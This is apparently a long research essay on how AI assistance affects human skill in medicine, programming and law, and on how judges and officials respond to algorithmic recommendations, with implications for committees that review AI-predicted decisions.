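Nobody has measured how fast members of a review body lose their skill when cases stop coming, or how much of it practice restores. Researchers have measured how well doctors, programmers and students work unaided after using an AI tool for minutes or months. Older research followed people who stopped practising a skill altogether. Although the AI studies involve more relevant technology, nearly everyone in them kept doing the task, so the older research better matches the situation of a committee that rarely sits.

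### Two colonoscopy studies with different results

During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers, so the rate is a useful measure of skill. The AI tools in these studies mark suspected growths on the screen while the doctor looks.

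The contested study of doctors mentioned earlier, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), used records from four Polish centres that installed an AI tool in late 2021. The tool was then on for some days and off for others. The study compared only colonoscopies done without the tool, in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

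The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, but it only randomised patients between days with AI and days without, so the comparison of before and after is observational. Between the two periods, on 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the later patients may have differed in ways the records don't show.

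One of the study's secondary results gives some evidence for this worry. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% a few months earlier without it. Either their skill had fallen so far that the tool couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, in which case the doctors need not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, and suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because the doctors in the unassisted group had already got worse.

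Margondai and colleagues list further published objections. The study has no data on how long doctors spent looking, and its secondary outcomes did not fall significantly. Advanced adenomas matter most, and doctors found practically the same average number per examination in both periods (0.062 and 0.063). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, classifies the finding as a signal, meaning that it suggests a hypothesis without establishing it.

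Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, also worked on a Norwegian trial with a different design. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Six of the doctors were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and are the ones to compare with the Polish veterans.

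| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 6 experienced |
| Examinations | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013 across three phases |
| When the second unaided measurement took place | While the doctors used AI on other days | After the doctors had stopped using AI |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp that the doctor judged to be 5 mm or larger |
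| Unaided rate of experienced doctors, before and after | 28.4%, then 22.4% | 28.3%, then 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that the odds of finding something fell. The Norwegian interval includes 1, so Pedersen and colleagues report no deskilling, but it also includes a moderate loss. Starting from 28.3%, an odds ratio of 0.76 would lower the rate to about 23%. Doctors would then find nothing in almost one in five of the patients in whom they would once have found something. At the other end of the interval, an odds ratio of 1.12 would raise the rate by a little over two points. The trial therefore makes a loss as large as the central Polish estimate unlikely, but it does not rule out a smaller one that would still matter to patients. A rough test based on the two intervals gives a p-value of about 0.07, so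 the Norwegian and Polish results are not clearly different from each other.

Both results could also be right. The Polish doctors still had the tool on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the tool is gone, which would make it more like a lapse of attention than a lost ability. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors became worse at detecting breast cancer on mammograms when they expected AI support. The studies also measured different outcomes, so a doctor who began to miss very small adenomas would have a lower detection rate in Poland but not in Norway, where growths under 5 mm don't count. The experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the tool much. Their detection rate with it was 26.7%, slightly lower than without it, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing.

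In a third study, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after AI was introduced and found that their unaided detection rates did not fall. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls the result reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious because doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

None of these doctors stopped doing colonoscopies. In the second period, the Polish doctors each did about 34 without AI, as well as those they did with it. If their skill really fell despite that much practice, the likely cause was using the tool on other days. Reviewers who decide cases with AI advice are in a similar position. When AI predicts reviewers' decisions and they review only a sample of cases, the more likely harm is lost practice, which colonoscopy studies have not tested.

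### Effort and learning in short experiments

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people online for the three randomised experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In each, one group solved a series of problems with an AI assistant that would give the full answer on request, and a control group solved the same problems without it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so the researchers took skipping as a sign of giving up. The session lasted about 15 minutes.

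| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI (AI group, control group) | Effect size | Skipped (AI group, control group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57%, 74% | −0.45 | 20%, 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71%, 77% | −0.20 | 10%, 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76%, 89% | −0.42 | 8%, 1% |

The effect size is Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread between individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The first experiment probably overstates the harm. Its analysis left out people who had solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could reach three by copying the assistant's answers. The analysis excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The second experiment tested everyone's ability beforehand. There, the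 effect was less than half as large, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

Part of the gap is probably practice that the AI group missed, since the control group had just worked through eleven problems themselves. Another part may be that people are less willing to make an effort after a spell of instant answers. A quarter of an hour is too short for anyone to forget how to add fractions. Unwillingness to make an effort would be a serious problem in a reviewer with a 200-page file, but a judge who must sign a ruling has stronger reasons to persist than an online volunteer on a flat fee. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so their results don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

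The harm was greatest among people who asked for answers. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had similar scores on the opening test, but people chose how to use the assistant, so those who wanted answers may already have been less motivated.

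In other trials, too, the effect on skill depended on how people used the tool. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found no evidence that access to an AI assistant harmed later unaided performance. Fewer than 40% of its participants with a plain assistant ever asked for a complete answer, and feedback that made people reflect on their own thinking reduced such requests and improved their later scores. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews more of this work. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about 1,000 high-school students, those who practised mathematics with a standard chatbot scored 17% lower on a later exam than those who practised without one. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of solutions had no detectable deficit. Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations,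 and most of the gain remained a week later.

Fan concludes that the effect on people's skill seems to depend on whether they or the AI do the thinking, though no trial has directly randomised this. If so, each case sampled under predicted review gives human reviewers good practice, and the danger is that they get too few cases.

### Programmers who did not understand their own code

Experiments on programmers are closer to a reviewer's work, because they test whether people can find faults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two tasks that required an unfamiliar code library. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* The effect size was 0.74. The AI group did not finish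 the tasks significantly faster. The research took place at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and so had no obvious reason to want this result.

The largest gap between developers with and without AI was in debugging, the ability to find out why code fails. Those without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. A reviewer who only sees finished, mostly sound work would get little of that experience.

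Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by what they did. The four who delegated everything were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. The seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The four who repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code took 31 minutes and scored 24%. These groups are tiny and self-selected, but the developers in the last one were busy throughout and still learned very little.

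Checking an agent's work may not teach much either. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a small web game. One group used an agent that edited the code directly and offered each change for approval. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so its users had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent's users built better games but did much worse on questions about their own code (effect size above 0.8), even though they could inspect every change and read the agent's summaries. Students who accepted edits automatically tended to understand the least. The same habit appears among people who tire of approving software commands.

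Students who knew more about web programming built better games when they used the chatbot, but novices who used the agent did as well as experts and differed only in their answers to the comprehension questions. A hospital that picks committee members by the quality of their AI-assisted work could similarly mistake novices for experts and appoint people who cannot judge a protocol without AI.

The gap may also widen with time. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 24% of students who had used AI could not recall any line of their code right after the session, and 41% could not in a later test. Among students who had worked without AI, the figure was 4% both times.

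### Legal reasoning and other expert judgement

The trial closest to a tribunal's work found no harm. Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota Law School ran a randomised study in which about 100 upper-level law students completed a sequence of tasks, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Students who had AI early on produced better work faster. They also did better than the others in later stages, when neither group had AI, as Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports. But AI tended to improve poor first drafts and worsen excellent ones, according to TaxProf Blog.

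This is good evidence that contact with AI doesn't always dull legal reasoning, but it doesn't show what happens to lawyers who leave the reasoning to a machine for years. The students also had to build on the AI's early work themselves, which gave them a reason to engage with it. The members of a rarely consulted committee have no such reason to study the thousands of decisions a predictor makes without them.

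People may lose the ability to detect bad cases more easily than the ability to recognise good ones. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) studied people who discussed news items with an AI that helped them judge which were real. They did better with its help, but became worse at spotting fake items without it. Their unaided ability to recognise real items stayed stable. If the same happened to a research ethics committee, it would still recognise sound studies, and the loss would show up only in the dangerous studies it approved.

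Professionals who use AI at work describe something similar. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), they spoke of "rusty intuitions" and reported declines in planning and quality-checking. A physicist said, "I always check the AI, and sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree." Self-reports like these are weak evidence of lost ability but better evidence of lost confidence, which may matter just as much. A reviewer who still notices the problem but no longer trusts her own objection is less independent, even though she has kept her skill.

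### What people forget when they stop practising

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew largely on industrial process plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the machine cannot. Operators who only monitor a plant lose the skill to run it by hand. Yet they usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may require the greatest investment in training. The same would apply to an AI predictor that almost never needs a decision from its committee.

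Airline pilots provide the best test of her argument, since autopilots do most of their flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

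Hand-flying skills can fade too. Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) tested 66 professional pilots and found that their manual performance depended on how much they had recently flown by hand. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach and found that long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Both studies compared pilots at one point in time and didn't track anyone's decline, but they suggest that a long career doesn't make up for a lack of recent practice.

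The most useful figures on complete disuse come from a meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), which combined 189 results from 53 articles. Less than a day after training, people had lost almost nothing. After more than a year without practice, the average loss was 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average person down to the 8th percentile of performance at the end of training. Cognitive skills faded faster than physical ones, and people lost more skill at tasks that required accuracy than at tasks that required speed.

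Checking a research protocol for a dangerous dose is a cognitive task that requires accuracy, and skill at such tasks fades fastest. But people in such studies have often learned a task only recently, and skills practised far beyond first mastery last longer. A judge with 20 years on the bench should forget more slowly than a trainee with a week's instruction. The loss of 1.4 standard deviations is therefore better read as a warning about lightly trained members than as a forecast for experienced ones. It also isn't a percentage of capacity, so it can't be used as the yearly rate in Sahoo's model.

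The closest case in office work is that of accountants whose firm had used automated software, without AI, for more than a decade. When the firm removed the software, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues that Scientific American describes. This is one group in one workplace, but it shows professionals losing a skill while staying in the same job. They probably didn't notice the loss until they needed the skill. Members of a committee that sits twice a year would at least find out every six months whether their skills had declined, and practice between sittings might slow the decline.

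### New members who never acquired the skill

All the evidence on forgetting concerns people who once had the skill. Suppose the hospital's ethics committee has nine members on staggered five-year terms, all of whom have read hundreds of applications when the predictor arrives. Three years later, only three or four remain, and after five years nobody on the committee has ever worked at a full caseload. From then on, new members must learn to review when there is little to review. Bainbridge similarly observed that former manual operators were supervising the first automated plants, and that later generations could not be expected to have their skills.

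Losing a skill and never learning it call for different remedies. *AI as Teammate* says that deskilling is comparatively easy to detect, because people do worse on assessments they used to pass, and that the obvious remedy is to restore the practice they lost. A member who never learned the work has no earlier score for comparison. Practice alone may not be enough for her, because she also needs someone to teach her, and the colleagues who could have taught her may have left.

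The Norwegian trial shows how hard it is to tell whether AI has kept trainees from learning. Its seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of patients before they used AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after they stopped. After adjusting for differences between the doctors, but not between their patients, Pedersen and colleagues found almost the same odds of finding polyps in the last phase as in the first (odds ratio 1.03, 0.79–1.34). They interpreted this as neither gain nor loss. But the two phases were about 17 months apart on average, and trainees might well have improved in that time. AI could have held them back, or they could already have reached the point where trainees usually level off. The trial can't show which, because it had no group of trainees who never used AI. It also had little final-phase data on three of the seven doctors, who each did 25 or fewer examinations.

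Training with AI can improve people's skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. In a trial of 968 people that Fan describes, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had participants practise empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation. In both cases the learners did the task themselves. An ethics committee could use AI in the same way, but its members get no practice if a predictor decides cases without them.

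New members may also bring skill from elsewhere, which makes a review body less dependent on its own cases for general expertise. A hospital can appoint working doctors, and judges usually arrive after years as lawyers, although fewer lawyers now gain trial experience. Outside experience helps less with skills that people can learn only on the body itself, such as knowing which risks it has accepted before and why. If the outside professions hand over their own work to AI, there will also be fewer experienced recruits.

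### Individual tests and group decisions

Every experiment described here scored people individually, mostly on tasks with a right answer, such as spotting a polyp. Committees and appeal courts often have to decide questions on which informed people disagree, and none of these studies shows what happens to their ability to do that together.

A committee might lose less of its ability to catch problems than its individual members do. Suppose each of the committee's nine members has a 30% chance of noticing a dangerous dose, independently of the others. The chance that at least one notices is 96%. If lack of practice cuts each member's chance to 20%, the committee's falls only to 87%. At 10% each, it falls to 61%. In that last case, testing members individually would show a loss of two thirds, while the committee would have lost a little over a third of its ability to catch the problem.

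That protection depends on the members missing different things. If they all learned the work from the same predictor's decisions, they may share its blind spots, and nine of them would catch little more than one. A member who notices a problem must also persuade the others, which takes skills the experiments did not measure, such as explaining a doubt they cannot yet fully argue for, or knowing which colleague's silence means disagreement. Members may keep these skills longer than technical knowledge because they use them in the rest of their working lives. But they may also lose them sooner, because a committee that meets twice a year and replaces its members every five years gives them little time to get to know each other.

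## How judges and officials respond to algorithmic recommendations

A reviewer who habitually signs whatever a machine recommends can stop using her skill without losing it. Judges and civil servants have received algorithmic recommendations for decades while keeping the final say, and researchers have studied how often they still apply their own standards. Most of the good evidence comes from American criminal courts, where risk scores estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date.

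These studies describe decisions made before 2025, with tools far simpler than a language model. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the field, notes that most risk scores rely on old statistical methods instead of machine learning. The judges also still had plenty of practice because they decided every case themselves.

### Bail decisions in Kentucky

From 2011 to 2013, Kentucky's score was a checklist of twelve questions. A court employee added up the points, to a maximum of 24. A new charge while another case was pending, for example, added seven points. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the judge learned only whether the total counted as low, moderate or high risk. The judge then made the decision in a phone call lasting a few minutes, according to Albright's slides on the system.

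In June 2011 the state legislature began to recommend that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. About 90% of cases fell into those two groups, but judges had been releasing only 32% of those defendants without money bail. If every judge had complied, the share of these defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. It actually rose by only 4, from 63% to 67%. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that the reform's modest effects faded as judges returned to their old habits.

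Many of the judges took the recommendation into account. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases just below the high-risk cut-off, where the recommendation applied, with cases just above it, before and after the change. Near the cut-off, the recommendation increased releases without money bail by 30–40%. This is compatible with the small rise in overall releases, because some of these defendants would otherwise have paid bail and been released anyway. The increase also started from a low base, and the median judge still released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail.

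The recommendation had this effect although it told judges almost nothing new about defendants, whose risk levels they could already see. Albright's explanation is that the legislature takes some of the blame for releases it has recommended. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the mistake is visible, whereas nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. To test this explanation, Albright looked at people facing minor charges who had no risk factors, and whom any judge would recognise as low risk. Even for them, releases without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points.

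The same law also required judges to consider the risk level. Albright estimates that judges were already doing so in about 80% of cases, and the 30–40% figure allows for this. The 2024 version of Albright's paper had put the effect at 50%.

If fear of blame explains how officials respond to recommendations, members of a review body could follow a prediction they privately disagree with. Suppose a hospital's system predicts that its ethics committee would refuse a study, the committee approves it, and a patient dies. The members would have to explain why they went against the prediction, and they would know this when they voted. They may still have their own standards, but if they follow the system to avoid blame, their rulings would no longer reflect those standards.

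Judges also followed the recommendation unevenly. In Albright's 2024 version, Black defendants benefited less from it than white defendants with identical scores. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges read "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as higher risk for Black defendants. Albright found that differences between judges explained most of the gap, because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendation. A judge could therefore treat her own Black and white defendants alike while the state as a whole treated them unequally, and reviewing only her decisions would not reveal the disparity.

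### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just on either side of the cut-off for a recommendation against jail or prison. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Still, judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations, and they seemed to use the scores less over time. In the 2024 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac report no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration.

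Judges departed from the scores most clearly over age. Young people reoffend more often, so the score counted youth against a defendant. Courts have a long tradition of doing the opposite, on the grounds that young people are less to blame for what they do. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation:

| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had always complied |
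|---|---|---|
| Probability of incarceration | Up 4 percentage points | Up 15 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | Up 12% | Up 53% |

The scores had about a quarter of the effect on young defendants that they would have had if officials had always followed them. This is good evidence that officials can keep an independent standard while receiving constant advice, although that standard weakened somewhat.

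Virginia's judges knew that their score forecast only reoffending, which is just part of what a sentence should reflect. A review body whose own decisions were predicted by an AI would lack this advantage. A system that forecast the judges' rulings, for example, would learn their leniency towards the young and include it in its predictions. The judges would then have no obvious reason to disagree with the system, and so fewer occasions to remember why they were lenient.

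The judges' other departures from the recommendations were less admirable, because they were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores widened racial gaps across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths. The gaps did widen in the courts that responded most to the scores. A review body can use its own independent standards to correct a predictor, but those standards can also be prejudices that the predictor was supposed to remove.

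Evidence from Virginia also gives some support to the idea that recommendations protect judges from blame. For sex offenders, the scores authorised only longer sentences for high-risk defendants, yet average sentences fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political protection when they wanted to be lenient. Several judges had told them in interviews that judges face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who wouldn't have.

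### Whether judges were right to override

The only randomised field trial of a risk score in court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues randomised whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine factors, before deciding on bail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in 1,891 cases, judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Seeing the score did not significantly change how often judges were too strict with people who would have behaved well or too lenient with people who went on to offend.

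The 70% figure doesn't measure deference, because the judges would have reached many of the same decisions without the score. The trial could also have missed a small effect. With about 945 cases in each of the two groups and an outcome that occurs in about 30% of cases, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is roughly plus or minus four percentage points.

In a later analysis of the trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the score alone would have led to more mistakes than unaided judges made, mostly in the form of unnecessary cash bail. The Dane County judges were therefore right not to follow the score more often.

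In a 2018 study of New York City, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues simulated decisions by a machine-learning model and estimated that it could cut crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. They also trained a second model to predict what the judges would decide instead of what defendants would do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that this second model also reduced crime more than the judges did.

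That second model is the closest thing in this research to predicted review, and its success is an argument for such review. A judge's decision reflects her standards, but also her tiredness, the defendant's manner and whatever happened in the previous case. A model trained on thousands of rulings averages much of this out, so it can serve the judges' goals better than they usually do themselves. But this was a simulation, and researchers could score it by counting missed court dates. There is no similar count for whether an ethics committee was right to refuse a study, so nobody could tell which parts of the committee's rulings were noise and which reflected reasons the model had failed to learn.

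Judges also differ widely in how well they override. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 62 bail judges and found that about 90% did worse with their overrides than the algorithm would have done, while the rest did better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that the successful judges were less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances, while the unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. These details are only suggestive because so few judges were successful. Which kind of judge remained would matter a great deal on a body that rarely sits.

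Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence shows no sign of over-reliance, and they think Virginia's declining use of its scores should ease fears of automation bias. That is a fair conclusion about crude scores that experienced judges often distrusted, but it is less reassuring about better tools, because a judge who ignores a poor score might well defer to a system that is usually right. Albright's results also show that a recommendation can change judges' decisions without giving them any new information, an effect that counting overrides can't detect.

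### Civil servants and the rules that depend on them

A civil servant who accepts a machine's advice may be deferring to it or may like what it recommends. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for deference, known as automation bias, and for what they call selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. In their three Dutch experiments, participants made decisions about teachers' jobs after receiving a prediction of each teacher's performance. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

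- The first experiment, with 605 members of the public, found no automation bias. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, even though other evidence gave them reason to doubt the advice.
- The second, with 904 people, repeated that result but also found selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a teacher from an ethnic minority, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.
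- The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither effect.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal may explain the difference. Shortly before the third experiment, it had emerged that the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal may have made civil servants unusually wary of algorithms and alert to prejudice. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group from before the scandal. If it is right, officials' independence depends partly on remembering a recent failure, and a system that rarely fails would give them few reminders.

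The experiments also show how a reviewer can exercise real discretion and still be a poor safeguard. An official who accepts bad advice about minorities but rejects bad advice about everyone else will have a healthy override rate, even though her overrides don't protect minorities.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes the broadest criticism of relying on such officials. It surveys 41 policies that require some form of human oversight and finds two flaws. First, people can't provide the oversight these policies require. They are bad at judging how accurate an algorithm is, and their corrections often make decisions worse or less fair. Second, the policies therefore give false reassurance. Because a human is supposed to catch mistakes, faulty tools look legitimate and governments can adopt them without fixing them. When something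 goes wrong, the official overseeing the tool takes the blame instead of the people who chose it.

Green would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve that case before the agency could use the algorithm.

The Virginia evidence partly answers Green. Judges there could not predict crime much better than the score, but they did stop people from being punished for being young because of it, which was a question of values. Taking away their discretion would have removed that protection. Still, Green's second point applies especially to predicted review. A hospital could cite its ethics committee as the safeguard for thousands of decisions that the committee never saw, and the committee's reputation would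 make the system look trustworthy. To meet Green's requirement of prior evidence, the hospital would have to show, before the system took over, that a committee with so few cases could still detect the system's mistakes.

### China's warnings to judges who depart from a prediction

Judges in the American studies could generally ignore a score without consequences, but Chinese courts have tried a stricter approach. Since 2020, the Supreme People's Court has required judges to search for similar past cases in several situations, such as when the law is unclear or when a senior judge with supervisory powers asks for a search. Many courts have software that finds these cases automatically.

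Some courts add a deviation warning. The software extracts the main facts of a case, predicts an outcome from past judgments and compares the prediction with the judge's draft. If the two differ too much, it alerts the judge, and in some courts the judge's superiors too. The *South China Morning Post* reported in July 2022 that judges who rejected a recommendation had to explain why in writing. That December, the Supreme People's Court declared that AI results were for reference only and that judges were free not to use them.

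There is a good case for such warnings, because people who commit the same crime should get similar sentences and judges often fail to give them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration cases in which outcomes varied enormously between judges who were randomly assigned their cases. A warning could make a judge notice that she had overlooked a previous conviction or was being unusually harsh.

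But a warning can also discourage a judge who has good reasons to depart from the prediction. In an invented example, the software predicts a sentence of 24 months and warns about any draft that differs by more than 20%. The judge thinks 32 months is right. She can write 32 and justify herself to her superiors, or write 28 and avoid the warning. If she chooses 28, the court's records will show a consistent sentence, and the software may later be trained on it. A colleague who copies the predicted 24 months without reading the file also triggers no warning. To find out whether its judges still think for themselves, the court would have to examine some of the judgments that matched the prediction.

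Little independent evidence exists on the warnings' effects. Chinese officials have publicised how much time court software saves, but those figures don't show how often judges changed a draft after a warning, or whether the change was an improvement. In *Automating Fairness?* (2021), a study of the courts' wider use of AI, Rachel Stern, Benjamin Liebman and two colleagues found that the data were incomplete and the algorithms often untested, and they listed diminished judicial authority among the risks. More uniform sentencing would not show whether the warnings improved decisions, because judges could be making fewer mistakes or giving up on justified exceptions.

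### Draft rulings from language models

A risk score gives a judge a label, while a language model can give her a complete draft ruling with reasons. Few experiments have given such drafts to sitting judges or officials. The closest ones, such as the Minnesota trial, involve law students. The trial's findings cover the quality of the students' work but do not show whether their own views of the case changed.

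Drafts will probably influence judges more than scores did. In Kentucky, a judge could depart from the recommendation with a few words on the phone. A judge who disagrees with a twenty-page draft has to write another one, or at least find the faulty paragraph and rewrite everything that depends on it. A draft also includes reasons for its conclusion, while a label of "moderate risk" leaves the judge to supply her own, which may lead her to a different conclusion.

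An experiment with the general public suggests that a writing assistant can influence people's opinions as well as their text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those given an assistant set up to favour one side were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers in a later survey also moved towards it. The online volunteers had less at stake than a judge, and many had probably not thought hard about the question before. A judge who has decided hundreds of similar cases should be harder to influence, though a new member of a committee that sits twice a year might not be.

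Courts have already issued drafts from language models under judges' names. In October 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, acknowledged that members of their staff had used AI to prepare error-ridden orders, which the courts had issued before the usual checks. Both judges had already withdrawn the orders. These cases show that a draft can bypass a judge's scrutiny altogether, but not how often this happens.

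### What a judge notices before deciding

Iris van Domselaar and Isabella Banks argue that AI tools can influence a judge by changing what she notices. Studies of overrides start later, once she has the facts in front of her. Their concern, according to Legal Theory Blog's *van Domselaar & Banks on Loss of Judicial Sight* (2026), is "judicial perception", the capacity to register the important facts of a case and give them their proper value. After working through three hypothetical cases, each with a different tool, they conclude that such tools might sometimes help but are more likely to draw judges' attention away from the particulars of a case, distort their view or entrench their existing biases. If this happened across the judiciary, they would expect a little-discussed form of deskilling, lower public confidence in procedural fairness and a loss of legal and ethical meaning.

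Suppose a judge has a 300-page file on a tenant's eviction. An AI summary accurately lists the unpaid rent, the dates of the notices and the terms of the lease, but leaves out a letter in which the tenant mentions that her son stopped speaking after their last move. The judge reads the summary and orders the eviction. If she had read the letter, she might have ruled differently, or at least delayed the eviction. No study of overrides would count this case, because the summary made no recommendation for her to defer to or override.

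Van Domselaar and Banks's argument is philosophical, and they offer no experiment to support it. Research also suggests that unaided judges notice less than one might hope. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a bail experiment in which a rule using only two factors best matched the decisions of about three quarters of the participants. US federal courts claim to weigh up to thirteen factors when deciding whether consumers would confuse two trademarks, but only two seem to affect the result. The judge with the 300-page file might have missed the letter anyway, and a good summary might have brought it to her attention.

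With AI, many judges may miss the same things. When judges read files themselves, one overlooks a letter that strikes another, and the second may write a ruling that teaches the others to look for such letters. If they all use the same summarising tool, they all miss what it leaves out. A court could test for this by giving the same files to judges with and without summaries and asking them afterwards what they remembered. This would be much easier than studying how judges' values change over decades.

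Judges who openly use AI tend to assume that they can separate reading from judging. Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling* reports that Judge McNall disclosed doing so in a British tax case. He wrote that the weighing of the arguments had "been entirely mine". He had chosen a suitable case, a procedural dispute that he could decide on written submissions without assessing any witness's honesty. Van Domselaar and Banks would probably reply that a summary already involves some judgement about what is worth including. Their objection is stronger for the eviction than for McNall's dispute, where most of what mattered was in the parties' own arguments.

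### A South African judgment on delegating decisions

In July 2026, a judge of the High Court of South Africa considered in *FJL v TGO* (2026) what would follow if a machine had done the judging. The case concerned a divorced father who wanted to move his two children from their private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge, a lawyer sitting temporarily, had ruled for the mother. Shortly before the appeal, the father's lawyers listed errors in one of the acting judge's judgments. Some citations led to the wrong case, some quotations combined passages from different cases, and one case, cited in five paragraphs, did not exist.

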